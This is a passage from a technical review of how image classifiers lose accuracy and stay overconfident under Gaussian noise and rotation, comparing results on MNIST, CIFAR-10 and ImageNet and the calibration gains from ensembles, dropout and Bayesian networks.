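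Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ in every direction in the space of images. Each wave pattern is one of these directions, so the noise has the same average strength at every frequency. Ordinary photographs contain mostly low frequencies, so compared with the image, the noise is weak at low frequencies and strong at high ones.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how a network responds to each frequency separately. Their test has four steps:

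1. Take one wave pattern and scale it to length 4.
2. Add it to or subtract it from each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, choosing the sign at random for each colour channel.
3. Record the network's error rate.
4. Repeat for every frequency, and plot the error rates as a map with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

A Wide ResNet-28-10 (a common convolutional network for CIFAR) trained on clean images had high error rates at all but the lowest frequencies. An ImageNet network showed a similar pattern. *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms* (2020) repeated the test on a smaller Wide ResNet and also found high sensitivity, especially at high frequencies.

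The test puts much more strength into a single wave pattern than Gaussian noise does, so the map does not directly explain errors in noise. Noise with σ = 0.1 contributes only about 0.1 along each wave pattern, a fortieth of the length in the test. Its effect comes from thousands of these small contributions combined.

Yin and colleagues therefore also tested random noise restricted to a band of frequencies, scaling the noise in each channel to length 8, the length of unfiltered noise with σ = 0.25. They compared the ordinary network with one trained on noisy images and one trained on adversarial examples. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others when the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, but far more when the noise was high-frequency. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes the same pattern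 in its review of this work, saying that networks that rely on low frequencies do better in high-frequency noise and networks that rely on high frequencies do better in low-frequency noise.

Networks rely on fine detail because it helps them classify clean images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with the low frequencies removed, leaving patterns that people can barely see, and the networks still reached over 50% accuracy. Training on clean images does not penalize a network for using such patterns, which noise easily obscures.

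Filtering out high frequencies prevents only part of the loss in accuracy, which suggests that they are not the whole problem. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a filter in front of it that kept only about the lowest 22% of frequencies. They did not report results for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, but under shot noise, which is similar, the filter reduced the loss of accuracy from 28.5 to 17.9 percentage points. On ImageNet, a comparable filter reduced the loss under Gaussian noise from 31.3 to 21.9 points. The filters also lowered accuracy on clean images, by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet.

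Filtering recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy, although the CIFAR filter cut the length of evenly spread noise by more than half. The geometry suggests that this is because filtering removes noise only from directions the network no longer uses. The noise in the remaining directions is as strong as before, and the network now depends entirely on those directions.

Frequency content also poorly predicts how some other corruptions affect accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that had the same frequency content as fog. On the most severe fog images, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network trained without this noise.

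### Accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10

In the Gaussian noise file of CIFAR-10-C, σ runs from 0.04 at severity 1 to 0.10 at severity 5. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) tested many networks on this file alone. The networks came from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks designed to withstand distorted or adversarial inputs. The ranking also includes an ordinary network for comparison.

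The ordinary network averaged 44.8% accuracy over the five severities, compared with 97.5% on the same images without noise. Both scores are probably a little higher than they would be on the full test set, because the subset used here excluded images that another network had misclassified.

Sarkar and colleagues show the results for each severity only as a plot, but we can estimate them roughly from the average. If the loss in accuracy grows in proportion to σ, accuracy is about 69% at severity 1 and 26% at severity 5. They describe the loss as proportional to the severity level, which taken literally would give 80% and 10%. Under the flat-boundary formula, errors rise slowly at first, so accuracy at severity 1 is probably between 69% and 80%.

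The best network in this comparison, LRR CARD-Deck, combines several compressed networks. It averaged 93.3% on the noisy images and 98.4% on the clean ones. A single network trained with Gaussian noise on half of its images came close, at 92.7% on the noisy images. These scores date from 2023, so newer networks may have passed them. The scores show that noise at these levels leaves enough of the image to identify nearly every object, so the ordinary network fails because of what it learned from clean images.

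Stronger noise hides information, or at least makes it much harder to learn. Ford and colleagues trained a separate Wide ResNet-28-10 at each of several noise levels and tested each network at the level it was trained on. Accuracy was 94.8% at σ = 0.025, 90.4% at 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. Each network classified more than 99% of its noisy training images correctly, so the errors at high σ come from a failure to generalize to new images.

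Accuracy in noise also differs between networks of the same design. Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues each tested a Wide ResNet-28-10, trained on clean images, on the shot and speckle noise in CIFAR-10-C. Ford's network averaged 59.3% on shot noise and 62.8% on speckle noise, while Yin's averaged 67.7% and 70.4%, although their clean accuracy was similar, at about 95% and 96%. A gap of a few points between two methods' accuracy in noise may therefore come from the training run or the test setup.

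### The conflicting results on MNIST

Cavey and colleagues found far lower accuracy on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 at the same noise setting. This is surprising because digits have strong contrast and simple shapes, which would seem to help them withstand noise better than photographs. Ford and colleagues' MNIST network lost only 2.3 points of accuracy at σ = 0.3.

| Work | Dataset | Training images | σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in noise |
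|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | MNIST | clean | 0.3 | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Cavey and colleagues | MNIST | clean | 0.22 or 0.05 | 97.4% | about 18% |
| Cavey and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | clean | 0.22 or 0.05 | 86.9% | about 63% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | clean | 0.04 to 0.10 | 97.5% | 44.8% |
| Ford and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | noisy | 0.25 | not given | 62.2% |

The table gives two values of σ for Cavey and colleagues because their "variance" of 0.05 may be a standard deviation. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that it is. A network trained on clean images is very unlikely to score 63% at σ = 0.22 when a more accurate one averages 44.8% at less than half that noise level. Cavey and colleagues also report that training on noisy images brought accuracy back to within about a point of the clean score of 86.9%. Ford and colleagues' larger network did not get that close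 to its clean score at σ = 0.15, even after training at that exact noise level. Both of Cavey and colleagues' results are plausible at σ = 0.05.

That makes the MNIST result even stranger, because σ = 0.05 is very faint noise. The obvious possible causes are normalisation, clipping and the black background.

Normalisation is the easiest to rule out as a cause of the order. If it comes after the noise, as in *ConwayNet* (2026), it rescales the image and the noise together and leaves their ratio unchanged. If it comes before the noise, the strength of the noise on the original pixel scale depends on the standard deviation of the pixels. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) gives this as about 0.31 for MNIST and between 0.24 and 0.26 for the three CIFAR-10 colour channels. The same setting would then produce noise about 1.2 times as strong on MNIST, a difference far too small to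 explain 18% against 63%.

Clipping could matter much more, because it brightens MNIST's black background by about 0.4σ on average. About 630 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels are black, so brightening them all by 0.4σ moves the image by 0.4σ × √630, or roughly 10σ, in much the same direction every time. The random part of the noise moves the image by no more than about σ across any one boundary. If brightening the background moves images towards a boundary, clipped noise can therefore push most of them over it, and the 50% limit for symmetrical noise no longer applies. On CIFAR, clipping affects fewer pixels and acts at both ends of the scale.

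Cavey and colleagues blame the uniform background, and another of their experiments supports this explanation. They set one to five random pixels to full brightness or to black. On MNIST, the bright pixels lowered accuracy by up to roughly 45%, while the black ones had almost no effect because most landed on pixels already black. On CIFAR-10, bright pixels lowered accuracy by only about 6%. The MNIST network was evidently very sensitive to bright specks in places that had always been black in training.

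One likely cause is the last layer, which has a separate weight for each position in the feature maps. Features never vary at positions where the training images are always black, so nothing in training keeps their weights small. Noise makes these features vary, and the weights then add arbitrary amounts to the class scores.

The clipping and background explanations are one and the same, because clipping shifts the average pixel value only when so many pixels are at the bottom of the scale. Cavey and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, which would require adding noise to the background and the strokes separately, with and without clipping. Ford and colleagues' noise formula has no clipping step, so clipping alone could in principle explain the difference between the two MNIST results.

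The network itself is another possible cause. Cavey and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a learning rate 100 times that of their CIFAR network, and its clean accuracy of 97.4% is low for MNIST. A poorly fitted network may have decision boundaries unusually close to the digits. Judging by these two networks, 18% is a poor estimate of an ordinary MNIST classifier's accuracy in faint noise, but it does show that high clean accuracy on MNIST guarantees very little when the background changes.

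### Noise on larger images

Gaussian noise also lowers the accuracy of ImageNet networks, but the noise has to be stronger. The accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell from 76.2% on clean images to an average of 44.9% over the five severities of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The average σ of that noise is about 0.20, compared with 0.074 in CIFAR-10-C. One plausible reason is that larger images show each part of an object with many more pixels, so a network can average out more of the noise.

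Among the older ImageNet networks, newer models reduced errors proportionally less on noisy images than on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, an earlier network, on clean images and 80% as many on images with Gaussian noise.

ImageNet-C stores its images as JPEGs, and the compression changes the noise slightly, which also affects the results. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy images. At the highest severity, it scored 57% when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the published files. CIFAR-10-C stores its pixels without this compression, so its scores are not affected in this way.

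Training on a much larger and more varied set of images does not remove the sensitivity either. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise visibly lowered its accuracy starting at severity 3, where σ = 0.18. The benchmark leaves out severity 5 because the noise there often hides the object. We can infer less about the network from errors at that level than from errors under the faint noise of CIFAR-10-C.

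## How confidence responds to rotation and noise

When rotation or noise lowers a network's accuracy, its confidence often falls by less, and on some images it barely falls at all.

### Confidence depends on the gaps between logits

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest term gives:

```
confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_top − z_k)))     summed over the other classes k
```

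Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the highest logit and the others. If the other nine logits in a ten-class network all trail the highest by the same amount, confidence is 99.96% for a gap of 10, 94% for a gap of 5 and 45% for a gap of 2. Rotation or noise can therefore halve a large gap with little effect on confidence. Confidence also does not depend on which label is correct. If noise moves a photograph of a cat into the region for trucks, confidence depends on how far the truck logit leads the others.

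Most classifiers are trained to minimize the negative log-likelihood, which keeps falling as the true class's score rises further above the others. Training therefore continues to widen the gaps between class scores even after the network classifies every training image correctly. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) notes that once a network reaches 100% training accuracy, further training eventually brings its confidence to 100% too. But the loss is computed only on the training images, so if these are all clean and upright, it doesn't penalize a wide gap on a rotated or noisy image, even when a wrong class has the highest score.

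### How far confidence has to fall

Suppose noise lowers a network's accuracy from 0.95 on clean images to 0.60, and its mean confidence from 0.96 to 0.85. Accuracy has fallen by 0.35 but confidence by only 0.11, so the overconfidence gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.25. A plot of confidence alone would look reassuring because it would show the fall in confidence but not the wider gap.

The overconfidence gap also sets a minimum for the expected calibration error. If group b holds n_b of the n predictions, then:

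```
ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |conf_b − acc_b|
    ≥ |Σ (n_b/n) (conf_b − acc_b)|
    = |mean confidence − accuracy|
```

The inequality holds because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the second line but not in the first. The ECE in this example is therefore at least 0.25 for any grouping of the predictions. It equals 0.25 if no group is underconfident.

In practice, ECE can be very close to its minimum, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes and tested it on kinds of object missing from its training set. Its mean confidence was 78.5% and its accuracy 44.8%, a gap of 33.7 points, and its ECE was 33.8 points.

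A classifier can be poorly calibrated even when its overconfidence gap is zero. If half its predictions have confidence 0.9, the other half have confidence 0.5, and each half is right 70% of the time, the gap is zero but the ECE is 0.20.

### Near-certainty far from the training data

Confidence can approach 100% on inputs that look nothing like the training images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built with ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks with the usual kinds of pooling, but not vision transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

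Multiplying all the values of any input x by a growing number α moves x along a straight line away from the origin.

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. These regions are convex, so once the line leaves a region it cannot return. After a finite number of crossings it must stay in one region for good.
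3. In that last region the logits are αVx + a, where V is a fixed matrix with one row per class and a is a fixed vector. The class k with the largest value of v_k·x leads any other class l by α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l). This lead grows in proportion to α, so the confidence tends to 100%.

For example, if the lead over a single rival is 0.5α − 2, the confidence is 50% at α = 4, 95% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20. The result holds for almost every starting input as long as no two classes have identical rows in V, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

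Temperature scaling cannot stop a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 100% as noise inputs are scaled up. It divides the logits by a constant, so the largest logit's lead over the others grows more slowly but still without limit. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) tested noise inputs scaled by a factor of 2,000, far outside the pixel range. Mean confidence was 99.9% for an MNIST network and 99.1% for a CIFAR-10 network before temperature scaling, and 99.9% and 99.4% after it.

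Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores shrink with distance from the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far enough away. The softmax alone therefore does not explain high confidence on distant inputs.

### What happens inside the pixel range

The theorem does not describe rotated or noisy test images. Rotation and clipped noise both keep pixel values between 0 and 1, and an image that already has a fully bright pixel cannot be scaled up without leaving that range. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

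They did find very high confidence within the 0-to-1 pixel range, but on strange inputs. They multiplied images of uniform random noise by a factor α and looked for the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After they clipped the scaled images back to the 0-to-1 range, at least 98.7% of them still had confidence above 95% on each dataset. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1, the CIFAR-10 median, and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to 1, which gives a nearly white image with scattered specks, very different from a photograph with faint noise.

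Without such scaling, confidence was lower. Hein and colleagues made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurred them and stretched their contrast. These images belong to no class, so they are an example of semantic shift.

| Training set | Test accuracy | Mean confidence on test images | Mean confidence on noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.1% | 46.3% |
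| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 94.9% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.0% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

Confidence fell on all three datasets but stayed far above the 10% or 1% that equal probabilities across classes would give. When Hein and colleagues then searched for the changes, up to 0.3 per pixel value, that raised confidence most, mean confidence on the noise images rose to 100% on all three. Some inputs close to ordinary noise therefore produce near-certainty, although these were found by deliberate search.

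### Why noise can raise or lower confidence

Noise can leave confidence high simply by spreading out the logits. Suppose the gap between two classes' logits changes linearly with the image, as in the flat-boundary formula for noise errors, and a clean image has a gap of 3 in favour of the right class. Noise then adds a random amount to the gap, with standard deviation s proportional to σ.

| s | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
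|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 84% | 89% |
| 10 | 62% | 95% |
| 30 | 54% | 98% |

As noise increases, confidence dips and then rises, while accuracy keeps falling towards 50%. Confidence rises because it depends only on the size of the gap between the two classes' scores, and strong noise makes that gap large, whether positive or negative.

Some evidence suggests that real networks can produce uneven curves like this. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) tracked softmax confidence on ImageNet images under increasing distortion, including Gaussian noise, and reported examples in which the confidence did not fall steadily. The paper uses these examples to argue for an alternative measure of confidence, so they may not be typical.

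A different effect lowers confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on upright MNIST digits and clean CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the shift grew, the signals in the later layers became weaker. They attribute this to the weights, which respond strongly only to a limited set of feature patterns that were common in training. The features of a shifted image match those patterns less well, so each layer passes on less of the signal.

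The remaining output comes from the biases, the constants that a network adds at each layer regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero and found that the biases alone gave probabilities close to the class frequencies in the training set, or about 10% per class on CIFAR-10. They also proved, for a simplified deep ReLU network, that the output stays large only if the features at every layer lie close to one particular direction.

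Some of their plots don't show whether the network is uncertain about individual images, because they average its predictions over many rotated 6s or noisy cars. That average would be flat even if the network were certain of a different class for each image. Their test on CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem by measuring, for each image separately, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities and the class frequencies. With K equally common classes, this divergence equals ln K minus the predictive entropy. The divergence shrank as the corrupted images became easier to tell apart from the training images, so the entropy of individual predictions rose on average.

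This is consistent with Hein and colleagues' theorem, which concerns scaling an image up. Scaling eventually strengthens the signal in proportion to the scale factor, whereas rotation and moderate noise change the image's pattern and can weaken its match with the learned weights.

The signal tends to weaken, but there are known exceptions. Adversarial changes to MNIST digits strengthened it and moved the predictions further from the class frequencies. Impulse noise on face photographs had the same effect in a network that estimated age. Kang and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages for noisier faces. Their measure also does not involve accuracy, so confidence on CIFAR-10-C could fall by far less than accuracy does.

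### A digit turning on its side

Averages over a test set can hide what happens to a single image. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in steps to make 12 images. Their LeNet, trained on the full MNIST dataset, classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" ran increasingly rotated images of a 1 through a network 100 times each, using dropout to randomly switch off half the units feeding the last layer. On the first image, the logit for 1 stayed well above the others in every run. On the middle images, the ranges for different classes overlapped, so small random differences between runs could change the predicted digit. The softmax output for a class could then fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. An ordinary prediction uses only one run, so its softmax output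 may be close to 1 even when another run would favour a different digit.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (Soni, Shah and Moore, 2020) repeated the rotation test and recorded the confidence. A slight rotation of a 1 lowered a LeNet's confidence in the correct label from 99% to 74%. At 90°, the network classified the digit as a 7 with 99% confidence.

As the digit rotates, the logit lead of "1" shrinks to zero, so confidence drops. After the image crosses the decision boundary, the new class's lead grows and confidence rises again, now in a wrong answer. Confidence is therefore low just before and after the prediction changes, but it can be high for errors at angles farther from the change. Digits cross boundaries at different angles, so mean confidence over a test set can fall smoothly even if many individual digits have already returned to 99% confidence. Each demonstration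 follows only one digit, so neither shows how often such confident errors occur.

### Image damage compared with unfamiliar objects

It is hard to compare how confidence responds to different shifts, because a shift that causes more errors should also lower confidence more. Su and colleagues addressed this by comparing shifts matched for loss of accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to recognize broad classes, such as "dog", and tested them on subtypes absent from training, such as new breeds. The broad labels still apply, so this is covariate shift by the definitions used here, although it changes the content of the images rather than their quality.

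They then applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to images of familiar subtypes. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find the one that lowered accuracy as much as the unfamiliar subtypes did, and recorded how far confidence fell at that severity. All figures below are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost (approx.) | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unseen subtypes |
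|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 broad classes | 30 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 (animals, from ImageNet) | 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 (objects, from ImageNet) | 39 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist, 25 biological orders | 13 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Mean | 28 | 17.3 | 9.9 |

For the same loss of accuracy, visible damage lowered confidence much more than unfamiliar content did. Both accuracy and confidence fall as images degrade, which also agrees with Ovadia and colleagues' broader comparison. But under corruption, confidence fell only about 60% as far as accuracy, so overconfidence grew by about 11 points on average. The 25-class ImageNet network was already overconfident by about 2 points on clean images, so its average ECE at the matched level of damage must have been at least 14 points.

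The contrast between damage and unfamiliar content may not extend to pretrained networks. Su and colleagues repeated the 25-class test with a network pretrained on ImageNet. For each point of accuracy lost, its confidence fell by almost the same amount under corruption (0.56 points) as under new subtypes (0.52). For the network trained from scratch, the figures were 0.76 and 0.37. That 0.76 is higher than the 0.61 implied by the table above, presumably because Su and colleagues averaged the corruptions differently.

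This comparison is limited evidence about noise and rotation. The corruption figures average over blur, weather and digital effects as well as noise, and only three corruptions could be matched on iNaturalist. Su and colleagues did not run the corruption test on CIFAR-100, and ImageNet-C has no rotations. A rotated digit has strokes almost as sharp as an upright one, so rotation might affect confidence more like an unfamiliar subtype does. The 7 that Soni and colleagues report with 99% confidence is consistent with that idea, but testing it would require comparing rotation and noise that reduce the same network's accuracy by the same amount.

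### When networks are underconfident

In Hein and colleagues' results, the ordinary MNIST network was slightly underconfident on clean test digits, with a mean confidence of 99.1% and an accuracy of 99.5%. With 10,000 test digits, that difference is too large to be sampling error in the accuracy. But the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks from the same experiments were overconfident by about 4 and 7 percentage points, respectively.

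*On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* attributes underconfidence mainly to stopping training before the network classifies every training image correctly, when the gaps between logits are still small. Wrong training labels can also cause underconfidence. If 20% of the training labels for some kind of image are wrong but only 5% of the test labels are, a network that learns the training frequencies will have 80% confidence and 95% accuracy on those images.

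A network that starts out underconfident can appear better calibrated after a mild shift, because its accuracy falls towards its confidence. In the two-class noise example above, confidence is 5 points below accuracy without noise and 5 points above it at s = 3, so the overconfidence gap is zero at some noise level in between.

Rotation could in principle make a network underconfident. Ordinary networks still classify about 40% or more of MNIST digits correctly when the digits are rotated over the full circle. If the drift that Kang and colleagues describe continued until each class had a predicted probability of 10%, confidence would be well below accuracy. None of the experiments described here found such underconfidence on rotated or noisy images.

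## Uncertainty from ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

Training on clean, upright images does not control how large a network's logit gaps are on rotated or noisy ones. Networks that fit the training images equally well can therefore give different predictions on rotated or noisy images. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks use these differences by making several predictions for the same image and averaging the probabilities.

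### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose ten networks each classify a noisy photograph with confidence 0.95, and seven predict "cat" while three predict "dog". The average probability of "cat" is between 0.665 and 0.68 (0.7 × 0.95 plus at most 0.3 × 0.05). This is close to the fraction of networks that predicted "cat", 0.7, and well below each network's confidence of 0.95.

If p_mk is the probability that network m gives to class k, then for any M networks:

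```
max_k (1/M) Σ_m p_mk   ≤   (1/M) Σ_m max_k p_mk
```

The left side is the confidence of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average of the networks' own confidences. They are equal when all the networks predict the same class, so averaging lowers confidence only on images where the predicted classes differ. Averaging also tends to raise accuracy, because the other networks' predictions can outweigh one network's mistake. If the networks are overconfident, both effects narrow the overconfidence gap. If they are well calibrated, averaging can make the combined prediction underconfident.

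Averaging the predictions of an ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its networks share. Soni and colleagues' LeNet classified a 1 lying on its side as a 7 with 99% confidence. If every network in an ensemble did the same, the averaged prediction would also be a 7 with 99% confidence.

Predictive entropy splits exactly into two parts:

```
H(average prediction)  =  (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)  +  I
predictive entropy     =  mean individual entropy  +  disagreement
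```

The disagreement I is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of network, or how much you learn about the prediction by finding out which network made it. It is never negative and cannot exceed the predictive entropy. *Looking at the posterior* (Linander, Balabanov and colleagues, 2022) uses this split to study noisy images. Its printed formula for the mean individual entropy lacks the minus sign, so code that copies it will give a disagreement larger than the predictive entropy.

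Here are three cases with two networks and two classes:

| Network A | Network B | Average | Predictive entropy | Mean individual entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Two networks that confidently predict different classes can have the same averaged prediction as two networks that each divide their probability between those classes. The two cases differ only in how the total uncertainty splits between disagreement and mean individual entropy. Researchers call the disagreement "epistemic" uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which weights are right and could be reduced with more training data. They call the mean individual entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the image itself. These names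 are only approximate, since a network can also spread its probabilities because it is too simple for the task.

### How each method produces its predictions

A deep ensemble is the simplest of these methods. You train M networks of the same design on the whole training set, each from different random starting weights, and average their softmax probabilities for the test image.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani used on their rotated image of the digit 1, needs only one trained network. Dropout normally switches units off at random only during training. This method also does so at test time, runs the same image through the network many times, and averages the results.

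A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights w in place of a single set of values. It starts from a prior p(w), which describes plausible weights before training. The training data D then turn the prior into a posterior, and the prediction averages over that posterior:

```
p(w | D)     =  p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)
p(y | x, D)  =  ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw
```

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), usually one that gives each weight its own independent normal distribution (the "mean-field" form). Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to maximize

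```
E_q[ln p(D | w)]  −  KL(q ‖ p(w))
```

The first term rewards weights that fit the training data. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes q for differing from the prior. To classify an image, you draw many sets of weights from q, make a prediction with each, and average the predictions.

These methods need different amounts of computing resources, which Ovadia and colleagues list. The table gives the amounts for k predictions per image, as multiples of what one ordinary network needs.

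| Method | Computation per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | k | k |
| Monte Carlo dropout | k | 1 |
| Variational inference | k | 2 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | slightly above 1 | 1 |

### Rotated and shifted digits

Ovadia and colleagues tested LeNet on both rotated and sideways-shifted MNIST digits. The shifts were cyclic, so pixels that left one edge came back at the other. The ensemble had ten networks, and the dropout and variational networks averaged 300 random predictions per image. Ovadia and colleagues tuned each method's settings on unaltered held-out images and repeated the MNIST experiment ten times.

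Accuracy fell for every method as the shift grew. The methods had similar accuracy, but their Brier scores differed much more. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score under large shifts. Its confidence was lower overall, and its high-confidence predictions were more often right. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated predictions on ordinary digits, but under shift it had a worse Brier score than every other method except, on the whole, the untreated network.

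Methods of similar accuracy can have very different Brier scores because the score also depends on confidence. A network that is nearly certain of every answer has a Brier score of about 2(1 − a), where a is its accuracy. Giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 always scores 0.90, and a nearly certain network does worse than this if its accuracy is below 55%. Ordinary networks are about 40% to 47% accurate on fully rotated MNIST, so a method can improve its Brier score a lot at large angles just by being less confident.

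On notMNIST, a semantic shift to images of letters, most of the methods still made high-confidence predictions with very low entropy, while predictions from variational inference had higher entropy.

### Eighty corruptions of CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks and tested them on 80 corrupted test sets, covering 16 types of corruption at five severities each. The ensemble again had ten members, and the dropout and variational networks averaged 128 predictions. The table gives quartiles over the 80 sets, so an upper quartile of 0.288 means that calibration error was about 0.288 or higher on the worst 20 sets.

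| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 |
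| Variational, last layer only | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 |

The ensemble's advantage is clearest on the hardest test sets. Temperature scaling lowered the median ECE almost as much as the ensemble did (61% compared with 71%), but it lowered the upper quartile much less (38% compared with 62%). Dropout's median was 0.003 lower than the ensemble's, but the table has no error bars, so this difference means little. Dropout's upper quartile was close to that of temperature scaling.

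On the mildest corruptions, the ensemble had a higher ECE than dropout or temperature scaling. It may have been slightly underconfident there, since averaging predictions lowers confidence even when the individual networks are not overconfident.

Two other sets of numbers in Ovadia and colleagues' appendix should be read with care. The CIFAR-10 Brier scores go well above 0.2, the maximum possible after dividing by the number of classes, so they can't have been divided, although the formula includes that step. The quartiles of the CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood also appear in reverse order, with the single network's 25th percentile given as 2.356 and its 75th as 0.578. With the quartiles swapped, the upper ones are 2.356 for the single network, 1.685 for temperature scaling, 1.684 for dropout, 1.628 for variational inference and 1.543 for the ensemble. The ensemble still does best, but temperature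 scaling, dropout and variational inference are much closer to it than they are on ECE.

Only five of the 80 test sets use Gaussian noise, and none use rotation. Ovadia and colleagues do not tabulate the noise results separately. The ordinary network that Sarkar and colleagues tested averaged 44.8% accuracy on Gaussian noise, so noise is probably among the harder corruptions. If so, the upper quartiles are a better guide to the noise results than the medians, and even the ensemble's ECE may well be above 0.11 in strong noise.

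The gain from ensembles does not seem to come from having more weights in total. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks, and neither accuracy nor calibration improved at medium or high severities. In a test with Gaussian blur, five networks gave most of the benefit, and adding more, up to 50, helped a little.

Applying dropout or variational inference to the last layer alone was no better than using a single network. One likely reason is that all the predictions then start from the same features. If noise makes the features of a cat image resemble those of a truck, varying the last layer's weights cannot recover the information the earlier layers lost.

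On SVHN house numbers, which are a semantic shift for the CIFAR-10 networks, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy, and the ensemble's entropy was also high. The last-layer methods did worse than the single network. High entropy on SVHN does not by itself show that a method can detect new classes, because temperature scaling also changes the entropy of familiar images.

The ensemble also had the lowest ECE on ImageNet, where Ovadia and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks. The median ECE was 0.102 for the single network, 0.072 with temperature scaling, 0.043 for dropout and 0.032 for the ensemble. The upper quartiles, in the same order, were 0.164, 0.129, 0.109 and 0.053.

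### Why variational inference led only on MNIST

Variational inference performed best under large shifts on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the ensemble beat it at every quartile of the Brier score and at the median and upper quartile of ECE. Ovadia and colleagues did not test why, though their two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the change in ranking.

On MNIST, every convolutional and fully connected layer of the variational network had a distribution over its weights. Variational inference is hard to train in deep residual networks, so on CIFAR-10 only one layer in each residual branch had such a distribution. Ovadia and colleagues also removed batch normalization, which rescales features during training, and changed the activation function, the prior and the starting weights. The CIFAR-10 comparison is therefore between two different networks as well as two ways of estimating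 uncertainty.

The distribution shifts also differed in a way that matters a great deal for Bayesian networks. Rotating or translating a digit moves its strokes but adds hardly any new local patterns, whereas many of the CIFAR-10 corruptions change the texture of the whole image.

### Noise on pixels that were always black

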